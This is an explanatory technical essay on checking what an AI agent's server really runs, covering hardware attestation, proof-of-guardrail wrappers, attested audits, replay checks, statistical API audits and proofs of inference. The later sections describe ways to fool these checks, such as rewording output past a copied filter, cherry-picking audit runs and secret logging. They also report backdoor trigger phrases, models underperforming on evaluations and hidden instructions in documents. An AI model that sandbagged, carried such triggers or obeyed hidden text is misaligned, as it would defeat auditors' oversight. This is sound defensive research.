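The physical attacks need someone to open the server, so several groups have proposed ways for a verifier to check where a machine is or who looks after it. Most start from the processor's unique identifier. Even a forged report usually contains the identifier of the chip whose key the attacker stole, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to that identifier. A verifier with a **list of known chips** can therefore reject an attacker's home machine even if its signature is valid. Meta now publishes the identities of its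 authorised servers in an outside log, after Trail of Bits found that evidence from any genuine AMD chip might have been accepted.

Ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Proof of Cloud, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from the cloud provider. It combines the processor's quote with one from a physical or virtual TPM, whose certificate comes from the provider. The startup measurements in the two quotes overlap, so the verifier can check that they describe the same virtual machine. The researchers built a prototype for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It wouldn't work on AMD's current processors, which have no runtime registers to compare.

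Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its customers than it could gain. This is plausible for an invoice, but less certain for data that a government might order the provider to hand over, or for model weights worth more than the provider's contract.

The members of the **Proof of Cloud Alliance**, a separate project with a similar name, jointly keep a public register that links chip identifiers to physical locations. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the requirements for adding a machine, including visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote. The process is slow and expensive, but no single company decides which machines are listed.

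**TEE Anchor**, Sakurai's own proposal, is simpler. An organisation reads the identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier does the usual checks, then confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches one in the organisation's certificates. If the organisation sells a server or suspects an attack, it can revoke the certificate immediately instead of waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no hardware was available.

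AMD and Intel have their own versions, which work only with their own chips. AMD can give a cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider, and Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement of ownership. Shen and Qin note that AMD uses the chip's ordinary version-bound key to deliver the provider's key, so a stolen root seed could presumably expose the provider's key too.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also protects against relay attacks when the evidence contains the server's public key. If the private key can leak only through physical access, and the organisation guards its machines, an attacker can't get it. But the key could also leak through the software flaws and weak random numbers that NVD and Sardar and colleagues list, so a verifier should still bind the evidence to the finished connection.

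A list can also contain a chip that someone attacked before the organisation bought it. Sakurai leaves the supply chain outside the design but suggests resetting a machine's keys on arrival where the hardware allows it. If a previous owner had taken the root seed from a second-hand Milan processor, a firmware update wouldn't help, because every later key comes from the same seed.

### An untrusted owner and an outside intruder

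Each response makes the verifier depend again on someone the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary:

| Response | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|
| List of known chips | Whoever compiles the list and guards the machines |
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider, its TPM certificates and its staff |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The inspectors and a majority of the members |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs, including its buyers and guards |
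| Physical security alone | Whoever controls access to the building |

Whether this is acceptable depends on the likely attacker. Suppose the accounts agent runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, and the company is worried about an outsider who has broken into the operator's network. The intruder can't put a device on the memory bus without getting past the guards. The company can require evidence from one of the provider's chips, and it takes little risk in trusting the provider's physical security, since the provider has no part in the attack.

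The same applies if the company distrusts the agent's operator, but the operator only rents virtual machines from that provider and has no physical access to the hardware. Proof of Cloud is most useful in this case, because it gives the company evidence that the agent runs at the provider and not on a server in the operator's office.

Guards do not protect against the software-only attack on Milan chips, because an intruder who took over the provider's management systems could attempt it from another country. The provider has to restrict who can replace the firmware on those chips, and a verifier cannot directly check that it does.

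The situation is much worse if the operator owns the servers. It can open them whenever it likes, and it needs to succeed on only one machine to obtain a key that it can use from anywhere. A list of chips compiled by the operator would include that machine's chip. A TEE Anchor certificate signed by the operator would be valid, but would show the company only that the operator vouches for itself. An outside inspector could confirm the server's location on the day of a visit, but the operator would still have physical access to it afterwards.

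The company could insist that the operator move the agent to a provider they both trust. If the operator refuses, the company can still use the evidence to catch accidental changes and intruders who never reach the hardware. It shouldn't send that machine a secret worth much more than the $1,000 and the effort needed to steal it.

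## What does a matching hash say about how the agent behaves?

If the hardware is sound, the evidence is fresh and the measurements cover every relevant input, the clerk's company knows from a matching hash that it is dealing with the approved accounts agent, but not whether that agent works well. If the approved agent misreads 2% of invoices, every machine with the approved hash will misread about 2% of similar invoices.

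A matching hash establishes which software is running. Supporting a claim that the software is safe, accurate or honest requires testing or examining it. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) illustrates the difference with an email program. An administrator who learns that a remote machine is running Outlook 5.1 wants to know that the program follows a security policy, but has to take the vendor's word for it. The certificates link the program to its vendor but don't test the vendor's claims about it.

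### A proven filter that misses unsafe content

Many developers say that a safety filter, often called a guardrail, checks what their agent does. People who use the agent over a network normally can't confirm this. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets a developer prove that a particular public filter ran, while the agent itself stays private:

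1. The developer starts a public "wrapper" program inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the filter's code and configuration, and the TEE measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its prompt can stay secret.
3. The wrapper passes the user's message to the agent and applies the filter to the agent's inputs, outputs and, where relevant, tool calls.
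4. The TEE signs an attestation that contains the wrapper's measurement and *H*(x, r), a hash of the message x and the response r.
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and the response, and compares both values with the attestation.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials, and the agent's response in another 100. The user's check detected the change every time.

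The protection made the agent slower, because data has to pass through encryption and network proxies to get in and out of the enclave:

| Step | Without a TEE | With the proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the content test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

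Producing the attestation took about another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. Over a month, that is about $140 instead of $8. The enclave needs a bigger machine because it keeps its whole runtime in memory.

The system therefore works as intended, at a price many businesses could afford, but Llama Guard 3, the filter it verifies, is much less impressive. On unsafe content, the filter had a *precision* of 0.59 (the share of flagged messages that were unsafe) and a *recall* of 0.54 (the share of unsafe messages that were flagged). For every 100 unsafe messages in the test, it missed 46 and also flagged about 38 harmless ones.

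The F1 score combines precision P and recall R in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't get a good score by flagging everything. The fact checker did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false claims, but still missed about one in five of them. A user would receive an equally valid attestation whether or not the filter judged the response correctly. In the content test, Llama Guard ran behind an outside API, so the measurement covered the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights.

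Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful response until the copy accepts it. If each rewording had an independent 46% chance of getting through, at least one of five would get through about 95% of the time. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that has jailbroken its filter and offers false advice with a valid proof attached.

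The developer might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper. If the private agent could run commands inside the enclave, it could bypass the filter after the TEE had measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. The measured wrapper would then have to supply any tools the agent needs. They also advise users to demand proofs for filters that have done well in public testing, and warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

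### Attesting properties instead of files

A machine could try to attest behaviour directly, as Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2004, partly because lists of approved hashes were becoming unmanageable. Users can install patches in different combinations, so a program with 20 optional patches can have 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million, legitimate versions. Each has its own hash, even if all of them follow the same security policy.

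Their solution was a trusted virtual machine, in this case a program that runs portable code such as Java. It can inspect a program before running it and watch its behavior. A remote party sends the virtual machine checking code, and the virtual machine runs it and signs the result. Any version of the program that passes is acceptable.

Haldar and colleagues built two examples. The first was a simplified file-sharing network, in which a dishonest participant could direct traffic at a victim by giving a false address or offering files that the victim didn't have. The checking code confirmed that each participant gave its own address and had the files it offered. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the check. The second example was based on a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server sent each computer a test of its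 speed and arithmetic precision, and used the signed results to decide what work to assign.

These checks are narrow. A participant in the file-sharing network could pass them by giving its real address and offering a file it had, even if it had filled that file with malware. The remote party also needs an ordinary hash to confirm that the virtual machine and its libraries are approved. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so the chain of certificates in their prototype started with the operating system.

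Sadeghi and Stüble reached a similar idea the same year, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, because they were concerned about competition. A large content provider could use hashes to refuse every computer that ran Linux, however secure it was. They proposed that a trusted third party evaluate each configuration and certify its properties, such as keeping programs strictly separate. The content provider would learn that the computer had the required property, but not which operating system it used.

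For the accounts agent, a certifier might confirm that a version never pays an account outside the company's supplier list. The company could then accept every certified version without maintaining its own list of hashes. But the certifier still has to establish the property for each version, and Sadeghi and Stüble concede that determining the properties of a real configuration is difficult, if not impossible, in practice. The company also can't tell from a certificate whether the evaluation behind it was thorough.

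### From an audited model to the one that answers

Some properties are easier to establish because a machine can measure them by running a test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to prove that a model received a particular score, and then to prove that the same model answered a user. Their design has three stages:

1. **Preparation** is optional. A TEE compresses the provider's model and signs a record that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
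2. **In the audit**, the provider sends an encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a record that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. It publishes this record in a transparency log.
3. **When the model goes into service**, a new TEE downloads the audit record and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the hash differs from the one in the record, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and signs a record that ties together the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

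The hash comparison in the third stage checks that the model being served is the one that was audited, so a provider can't pass the audit with a careful model and then serve a cheaper one. The provider doesn't see the audit questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor doesn't see the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts for each of three tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and a test of toxic replies:

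| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit | Twice as many cores, no enclave, 4-bit | Graphics chip, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Most of the enclave's cost comes from its lack of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip, but that ratio matches the ordinary processor, which cost $2.61. The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. They expect a TEE with a graphics chip to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times.

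In the table's first three columns, the same compressed model's accuracy varied by four percentage points because the engine picks tokens partly at random. If the audit's pass mark had been 52%, the model would have passed once and failed twice. A provider could run an attested audit several times and publish only the best result, and the record would still be genuine. The measured audit code could prevent this by logging each run before it starts and waiting for the log to confirm the entry before continuing.

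Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the compressed model and serve the original, treating the audit as a valid approximation. This is a weaker inference than the one from a matching hash, because the record proves that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the compressed one, though their context sizes (the amount of text a model can process at once) also differed.

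### Chains of evidence in PAL\*M

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend attested audits to other stages of a model's life and to graphics chips. They define a property as a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For an evaluation, the relation is:

score = Eval(model, tokeniser, test data)

The TEE hashes the model, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score, and the processor signs the result along with a report from the graphics chip. Similar definitions cover preparing data, training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), compression, single answers and whole conversations.

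A verifier can join these records wherever a hash in one matches a hash in another. Suppose one record shows that model *a* became model *b* through fine-tuning, a second shows that *b* scored 92% on a test, and a third shows that *b* produced today's answer. Together they connect the answer to the training data and the score. If only *a* was tested, the score may not hold for *b*, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

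Large datasets created a difficulty. They often stay on an untrusted disk, and training programs read them in random order, so hashing the records one after another would give a different value on every run. PAL\*M gives each record a number, hashes the record together with its position, and multiplies the results:

*M* = *h*(record 1, 1) × *h*(record 2, 2) × … × *h*(record n, n) mod q

Here q is a large prime number. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the program can read the records in any order. If the host swaps two records on the disk, their positions no longer match, so the product changes.

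On a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, attesting an MMLU evaluation accounted for 0.9% to 2.5% of the time when the test data fitted in memory, and added 8% to 11% when the data stayed on disk. The relative overhead was larger for a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B, where attestation raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because hashing the model took 27 seconds. The same hash covered all 50 prompts in a conversation, so the total time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds.

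Chantasantitam and colleagues recognise that a provider might publish only favourable answers. They suggest that verifiers issue expiring nonces or demand a record of the whole conversation. Their definitions do not list an agent's tools separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related design whose attestation also identifies the system prompt.

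### When a model has to judge the property

A program can compute a benchmark score, but deciding whether an agent has obeyed a privacy law is harder because someone has to interpret the law. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines exact checks with this kind of judgement in a system for regulators who want to test agents.

A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A measured monitor then compares the hash of each call the agent makes with the hash of the expected one. This stopped every unexpected tool call in the tests. It would suit the accounts agent less well, because the planner would have to list the payment before the agent has read the amount on the invoice.

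To decide whether a disclosure of personal data is lawful under the EU's GDPR or the American health privacy law HIPAA, the monitor asks a fixed language model to act as judge. Duddu and colleagues ran the judge with three different agent models:

| Agent's model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
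| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The judge was the same in every row, so its hash would have been too. A regulator who had seen only the Llama and Ministral results might have expected the judge to catch everything. The percentages come from a pool of 75 unlawful and 75 lawful cases, and the paper counts only those in which the agent sent the data, so the true rates are uncertain. Duddu and colleagues say that the judge's accuracy is supported by tests but not by a proof.

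KNOX limits which operating system functions the agent may use for each request, but the processor's attestation quote doesn't directly confirm that the machine installed those limits. Duddu and colleagues leave that check for future work.

### When a past evaluation carries over

The best argument for environment hashing as a safety measure is that it lets a past evaluation count as evidence about a running agent. Testing an agent thoroughly can take weeks, so a customer can't repeat the tests before every task. A matching hash can show that today's agent is the one the auditors tested.

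For this to work, everything that affects the test result has to be the same in service:

| What has to match | What a difference can do | Can a hash confirm the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.9% on MMLU at 16 bits and 51.4% at 4 bits | Yes |
| Prompt | The same model's published score is 66.7% when the prompt includes five worked examples | Yes, if the hash covers the prompt |
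| Tools | An agent that is harmless with a €500 payment cap may be dangerous without one | Yes for measured tools, but not for code on someone else's server |
| Settings | A higher temperature makes unusual replies more likely | Yes, if the hash covers the values or a rule that limits them |
| Inputs | Unfamiliar invoices may cause more errors | No |

The agent's saved memory counts as an input. Schnabl and colleagues start each user's session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so every session begins from the same state. By contrast, an accounts agent that has collected notes about suppliers for six months is no longer in the state the auditors tested.

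Even when everything matches, a test gives only a rate. If an agent makes no wrong payments in n independent tests, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes 3,000 tests without an error could still have a true error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month could see ten wrong payments monthly, even though the agent has a perfect test record and a matching hash. Sokolov also points out that an attested record shows which machine state produced an output, but that the same model might have given a different output to the same input.

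A stable identity also helps people learn from failures. If one customer finds that the approved agent pays duplicate invoices twice, every other customer with the same hash knows their agent has the same flaw and can remove the hash from their approved list. Schnabl and colleagues add that a user could show a regulator the signed record of a bad answer as evidence that the audit had missed something.

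Few customers can use this argument yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer attested answers through their ordinary interfaces, although both companies sell the underlying hardware protection. It finds no documentation of such a service from Anthropic or OpenAI. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

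### Where the inference fails

**Hidden flaws** in the tested agent are also present in every copy with the same hash. Suppose someone has trained the accounts agent's model to pay a particular account whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. If none of the 3,000 test invoices contains the phrase, the agent passes, and every customer whose hash matches receives the same backdoor. A model may also respond differently to inputs that look like a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as a problem for auditors. Attestation proves that the test ran as described, but a model that hides an ability during the test can still have it in service.

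Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test measures the right things. A customer sees the score and a hash of the test, and has to rely on the auditor or a regulator for that judgment.

**Malicious text** can make an approved agent do something it never did in testing. Bicakci describes a system that evaluates grant proposals, and lists several ways applicants seeking high scores could hide instructions in them, including white text on a white background, file metadata and invisible characters. The system converts each proposal to plain visible text, records hashes of the original and cleaned versions, and reports anything suspicious. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it and compare the hashes to verify it. Bicakci still considers such attacks an open problem, because an applicant can write a misleading instruction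 in ordinary visible sentences.

An evaluation can include attacks of this kind, but its result covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Attackers can read about the defence and try a new attack, which won't change the hash.

**New situations** can raise the failure rate without anyone attacking the agent or altering it. Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of ordinary invoices wrong and 10% of invoices in foreign currencies. If 1% of the test invoices were in foreign currencies, the overall error rate in the test would be:

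0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

The company then takes on overseas suppliers, and the share of foreign invoices rises to 20%:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

The agent now makes about ten times as many mistakes as the evaluation predicted, even though its weights, prompt, tools, settings and hash are the same. To notice this, the company has to keep track of the agent's inputs as well as its configuration. If auditors publish separate results for each kind of invoice, the company can recalculate the expected error rate for its own mix of invoices. It needs a new test for any kind the auditors didn't try.

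## What can be checked without trusting the hardware?

An environment hash is only as reliable as the hardware key that signs it, and an operator who owns the servers may be able to steal that key. A verifier can also test the agent's work directly by repeating the model's calculation, comparing many replies with those of a known model, or asking for a mathematical proof of the calculation. These methods don't depend on a chip maker's signature, but they mostly test the model and leave the rest of the runtime unchecked.

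### Repeating the calculation

Suppose an auditor has the accounts agent's weights and receives the prompt and reply for one invoice. The auditor can feed the prompt and reply into the model together and check at each position whether the model would have chosen the next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chip often processes text three to five times faster this way than by generating it one token at a time, because it handles many tokens at once.

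With exact arithmetic, any difference would be suspicious. But graphics chips round their results as they add, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

A serving engine usually processes several customers' requests together as a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same invoice can therefore produce slightly different results at a busy time of day. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

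Running the same prompt again often produces a different output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt through a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the likeliest token, and got 80 different replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and never got exactly the same output as from their own copies of the models.

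### Making honest runs match exactly

Engineers can write *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but these can be slow. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that they more than doubled the response time of the serving engine vLLM. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed reproducible results cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

Newer designs have less overhead. *BlockLock* fixes the batch shape instead of rewriting the routines, and this increases response time by 5.4% to 6.9%. *Vosti* (2026) describes a deterministic engine that performs about as well as production engines when most of the work is generating text.

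An operator may not need special routines. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary engines produce identical bits if the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size are all the same. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, so the operator has to record one extra number per step. A few routines for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

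The auditor doesn't need the same kind of chip as the one that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, every intermediate value compared matched the chips' own. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models.

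Exact matching can also reveal changes to the runtime, because a different numerical library, or extra requests that the operator hid in the batch, can change the last bits of the result. The auditor can detect such changes without a signature from the hardware, but only if they affect the arithmetic.

### Allowing for small differences

If the operator can't make its runs match exactly, the auditor can set a tolerance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. Each record covers 32 tokens and takes 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes the values and rejects the reply if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size. The auditor also limits the smaller differences in values whose exponents match.

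In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. A changed system prompt caused at least 67, even when the change was only a short instruction to praise tacos, and a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in some of the same experiments, so it may do worse elsewhere. They also warn that small prompt edits are harder to detect, and that the margin for telling 8-bit from 16-bit calculation is narrow.

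A provider can cheat TOPLOC by having a small model write the reply and then running the large model once over the finished text to produce genuine records.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, also checks how the engine chose each token. Many engines add random noise to every token's score and pick the highest total. A number called the *seed* determines the noise, so an auditor with the same seed can recompute the totals and measure the gap:

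gap = (total for the auditor's token) − (total for the provider's token)

The gap is zero if both chose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, while repeated gaps of 3 would suggest a different model or setting.

Token-DiFR separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the model's working memory. Its standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips.

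Both methods require the weights and the full prompt, so customers of a closed model can't use them. Token-DiFR normally needs the seed too. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the auditor doesn't need the seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only for those requests.

### How many replies to check

An auditor can check a random sample instead of every reply. Suppose the operator alters 1% of replies, and a check always catches an altered one. Each randomly chosen reply has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one altered reply is:

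1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The result is almost the same whether the operator sends 100,000 replies or 100 million. Catching rarer alterations takes more checks. Cankaya uses the same formula to show that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who alters 0.1% of replies. For requests of 6,000 tokens to a large model, running that many checks a day would keep about three server processors busy with the arithmetic alone. The processors also have to imitate a graphics chip, which would probably raise the number needed at least tenfold.

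The 95% figure depends on how reliably each check catches an altered reply. If a check catches only half of the altered replies, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching at least one. False alarms also add up. If one honest reply in 1,000 fails its check, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks.

Sampling works well against an operator who uses a cheaper model to save money, because the operator has to do it often to save much, and a random sample is then likely to include some of those replies. A single theft is harder to catch. If the operator alters one reply out of 10,000 to redirect a large payment, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of including it, and the money may be gone before the auditor finds it. For sampling to work, the operator must not know in advance which replies the auditor will check.

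### Testing an API from outside

A customer without the weights can still compare a service's replies with those of a trusted source. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against providers who try to avoid detection:

- **Text classifiers** are programs trained to recognise a model's style. They were right about 50% of the time when they had to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for telling different models apart.
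- **Asking the model its name** failed when a system prompt told the model to give a different one.
- **Comparing two sets of replies statistically** could detect some 8-bit models, but not when the provider used the compressed model for only 20% of requests. The test then raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.
- **Benchmarks** barely changed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send them to the proper model.

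Token probabilities gave a stronger signal than text alone. However, the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop supplying the probabilities.

Cai and colleagues concluded that TEEs were the most robust defense against substitution in software. In their test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, a TEE reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. They acknowledged that users must then trust the hardware maker instead of the provider, and that providers have to agree to offer TEEs. They wrote this in April 2025, six months before TEE.fail showed that an operator could cheaply steal an Intel server's key.

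Outside tests have since become much better at detecting a complete swap of one model for another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for services that resell access to other companies' models. The audit asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of answers can be used to identify the model. Each audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

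In a controlled experiment, the researchers staged all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. They didn't test actual resellers. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents to collect the stored answers.

The same audit does not reliably detect an edited prompt. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it missed minor changes to the prompt or settings at least 69% of the time, while DeepSeek Flash failed the audit almost every time the prompt imposed a style or format. When a model fails, the customer can't tell whether the provider changed the model or something around it. An edit that makes the model favour one supplier might not change which colours it picks, and a reseller that recognises the audit's questions can pass them to the proper model.

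Audits designed to ignore such changes don't fully succeed either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged 78% of substituted models, but also 61% of cases where only the reasoning effort had changed.

### Proving the calculation

A provider can also prove mathematically that a model produced a reply. It first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. For each reply it then proves a statement of this form:

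reply = F(weights, prompt, seed)

F is the exact calculation, and the weights are those in the commitment. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

Checking a result can be much faster than calculating it because a random test exposes almost any error. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the matrices W and X gives Y. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares Yr with W(Xr). If Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, calculating Y the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million. The verifier must see the matrices to run this test, known as Freivalds' check, but proof systems use related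 methods that work on committed values.

Proofs have become much faster since the first systems for language models:

| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One full calculation | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs (September 2026) | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |
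| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | All layers for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed. At 111 tokens per second, a batch of 24 takes about 220 seconds. FlashProve uses 16 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By default, each of its proofs confirms one token, the most likely next token, while Sable's proof covers every token of a reply.

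Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs about 6.4 cents in computing for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 proofs would leak a provider's secret weights.

These systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one most providers run. They need exact whole-number arithmetic, so they convert the model first. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to the customer's reply only if the provider serves the converted model.

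Proving only part of the work saves time but can miss faults. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the provider commit to the values passed between the parts of the model before it learns which parts it must prove. In their test on a 70-billion-parameter model, the provider proved the first and last parts and three of the other 161. If one of those 161 was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 separate audits of the same fault.

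The choice of which parts to check also has to come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can keep making new commitments until the check misses the false part. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to the ordinary calculation, so the provider doesn't have to convert its model. The commitment includes hidden system prompts, which lets a customer detect a substituted prompt without reading the approved one. But with the default settings, a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The main experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

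### Which alterations each method catches

The table assumes that the hardware is sound, the hash covers the altered component and the auditor has whatever the method requires:

| Alteration | Environment hash | Repeating the calculation | Statistical test | Proof of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped weights | Yes | Yes, though slight compression takes many tokens | Usually; often misses 8-bit versions and partial swaps | Yes |
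| Edited prompt | Yes | Usually, if the auditor has the approved prompt | Sometimes | Yes, if the proof fixes the prompt |
| Removed filter | Yes | Only if the auditor also runs the filter | Only if the test includes forbidden requests | Only if the proof covers the filter |
| Replaced tool | Yes, unless it runs on someone else's server | Only if the auditor can repeat the tool's work | No, if the model's text stays the same | No, if the proof covers only the model |
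| Secret logging | Yes | No | No | No |

The filter and the tool run outside the model, so a proof of the model's calculation stays valid even if someone swaps the payment tool. The company can catch the swap more simply by comparing its bank statement with the invoices, but only after the payment has gone out.

Secret logging is harder to detect because it needn't change any result. Suppose the operator adds a line of code that copies every invoice to another server. The agent's reply stays the same, so repeating the calculation gives a match, the statistics look normal and any proof is valid. Even Cankaya's bit-for-bit comparison can't detect the copying, because it doesn't affect the model's arithmetic. The environment hash changes if the new line is in measured code, but it can't reveal copying that was already in the approved version.

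An operator with a stolen hardware key can forge the hash. Re-running randomly chosen requests can still expose a swap to a cheaper model, but none of the other methods in the table will detect hidden logging. A company that sends confidential invoices therefore still has to trust the hardware and whoever guards it.
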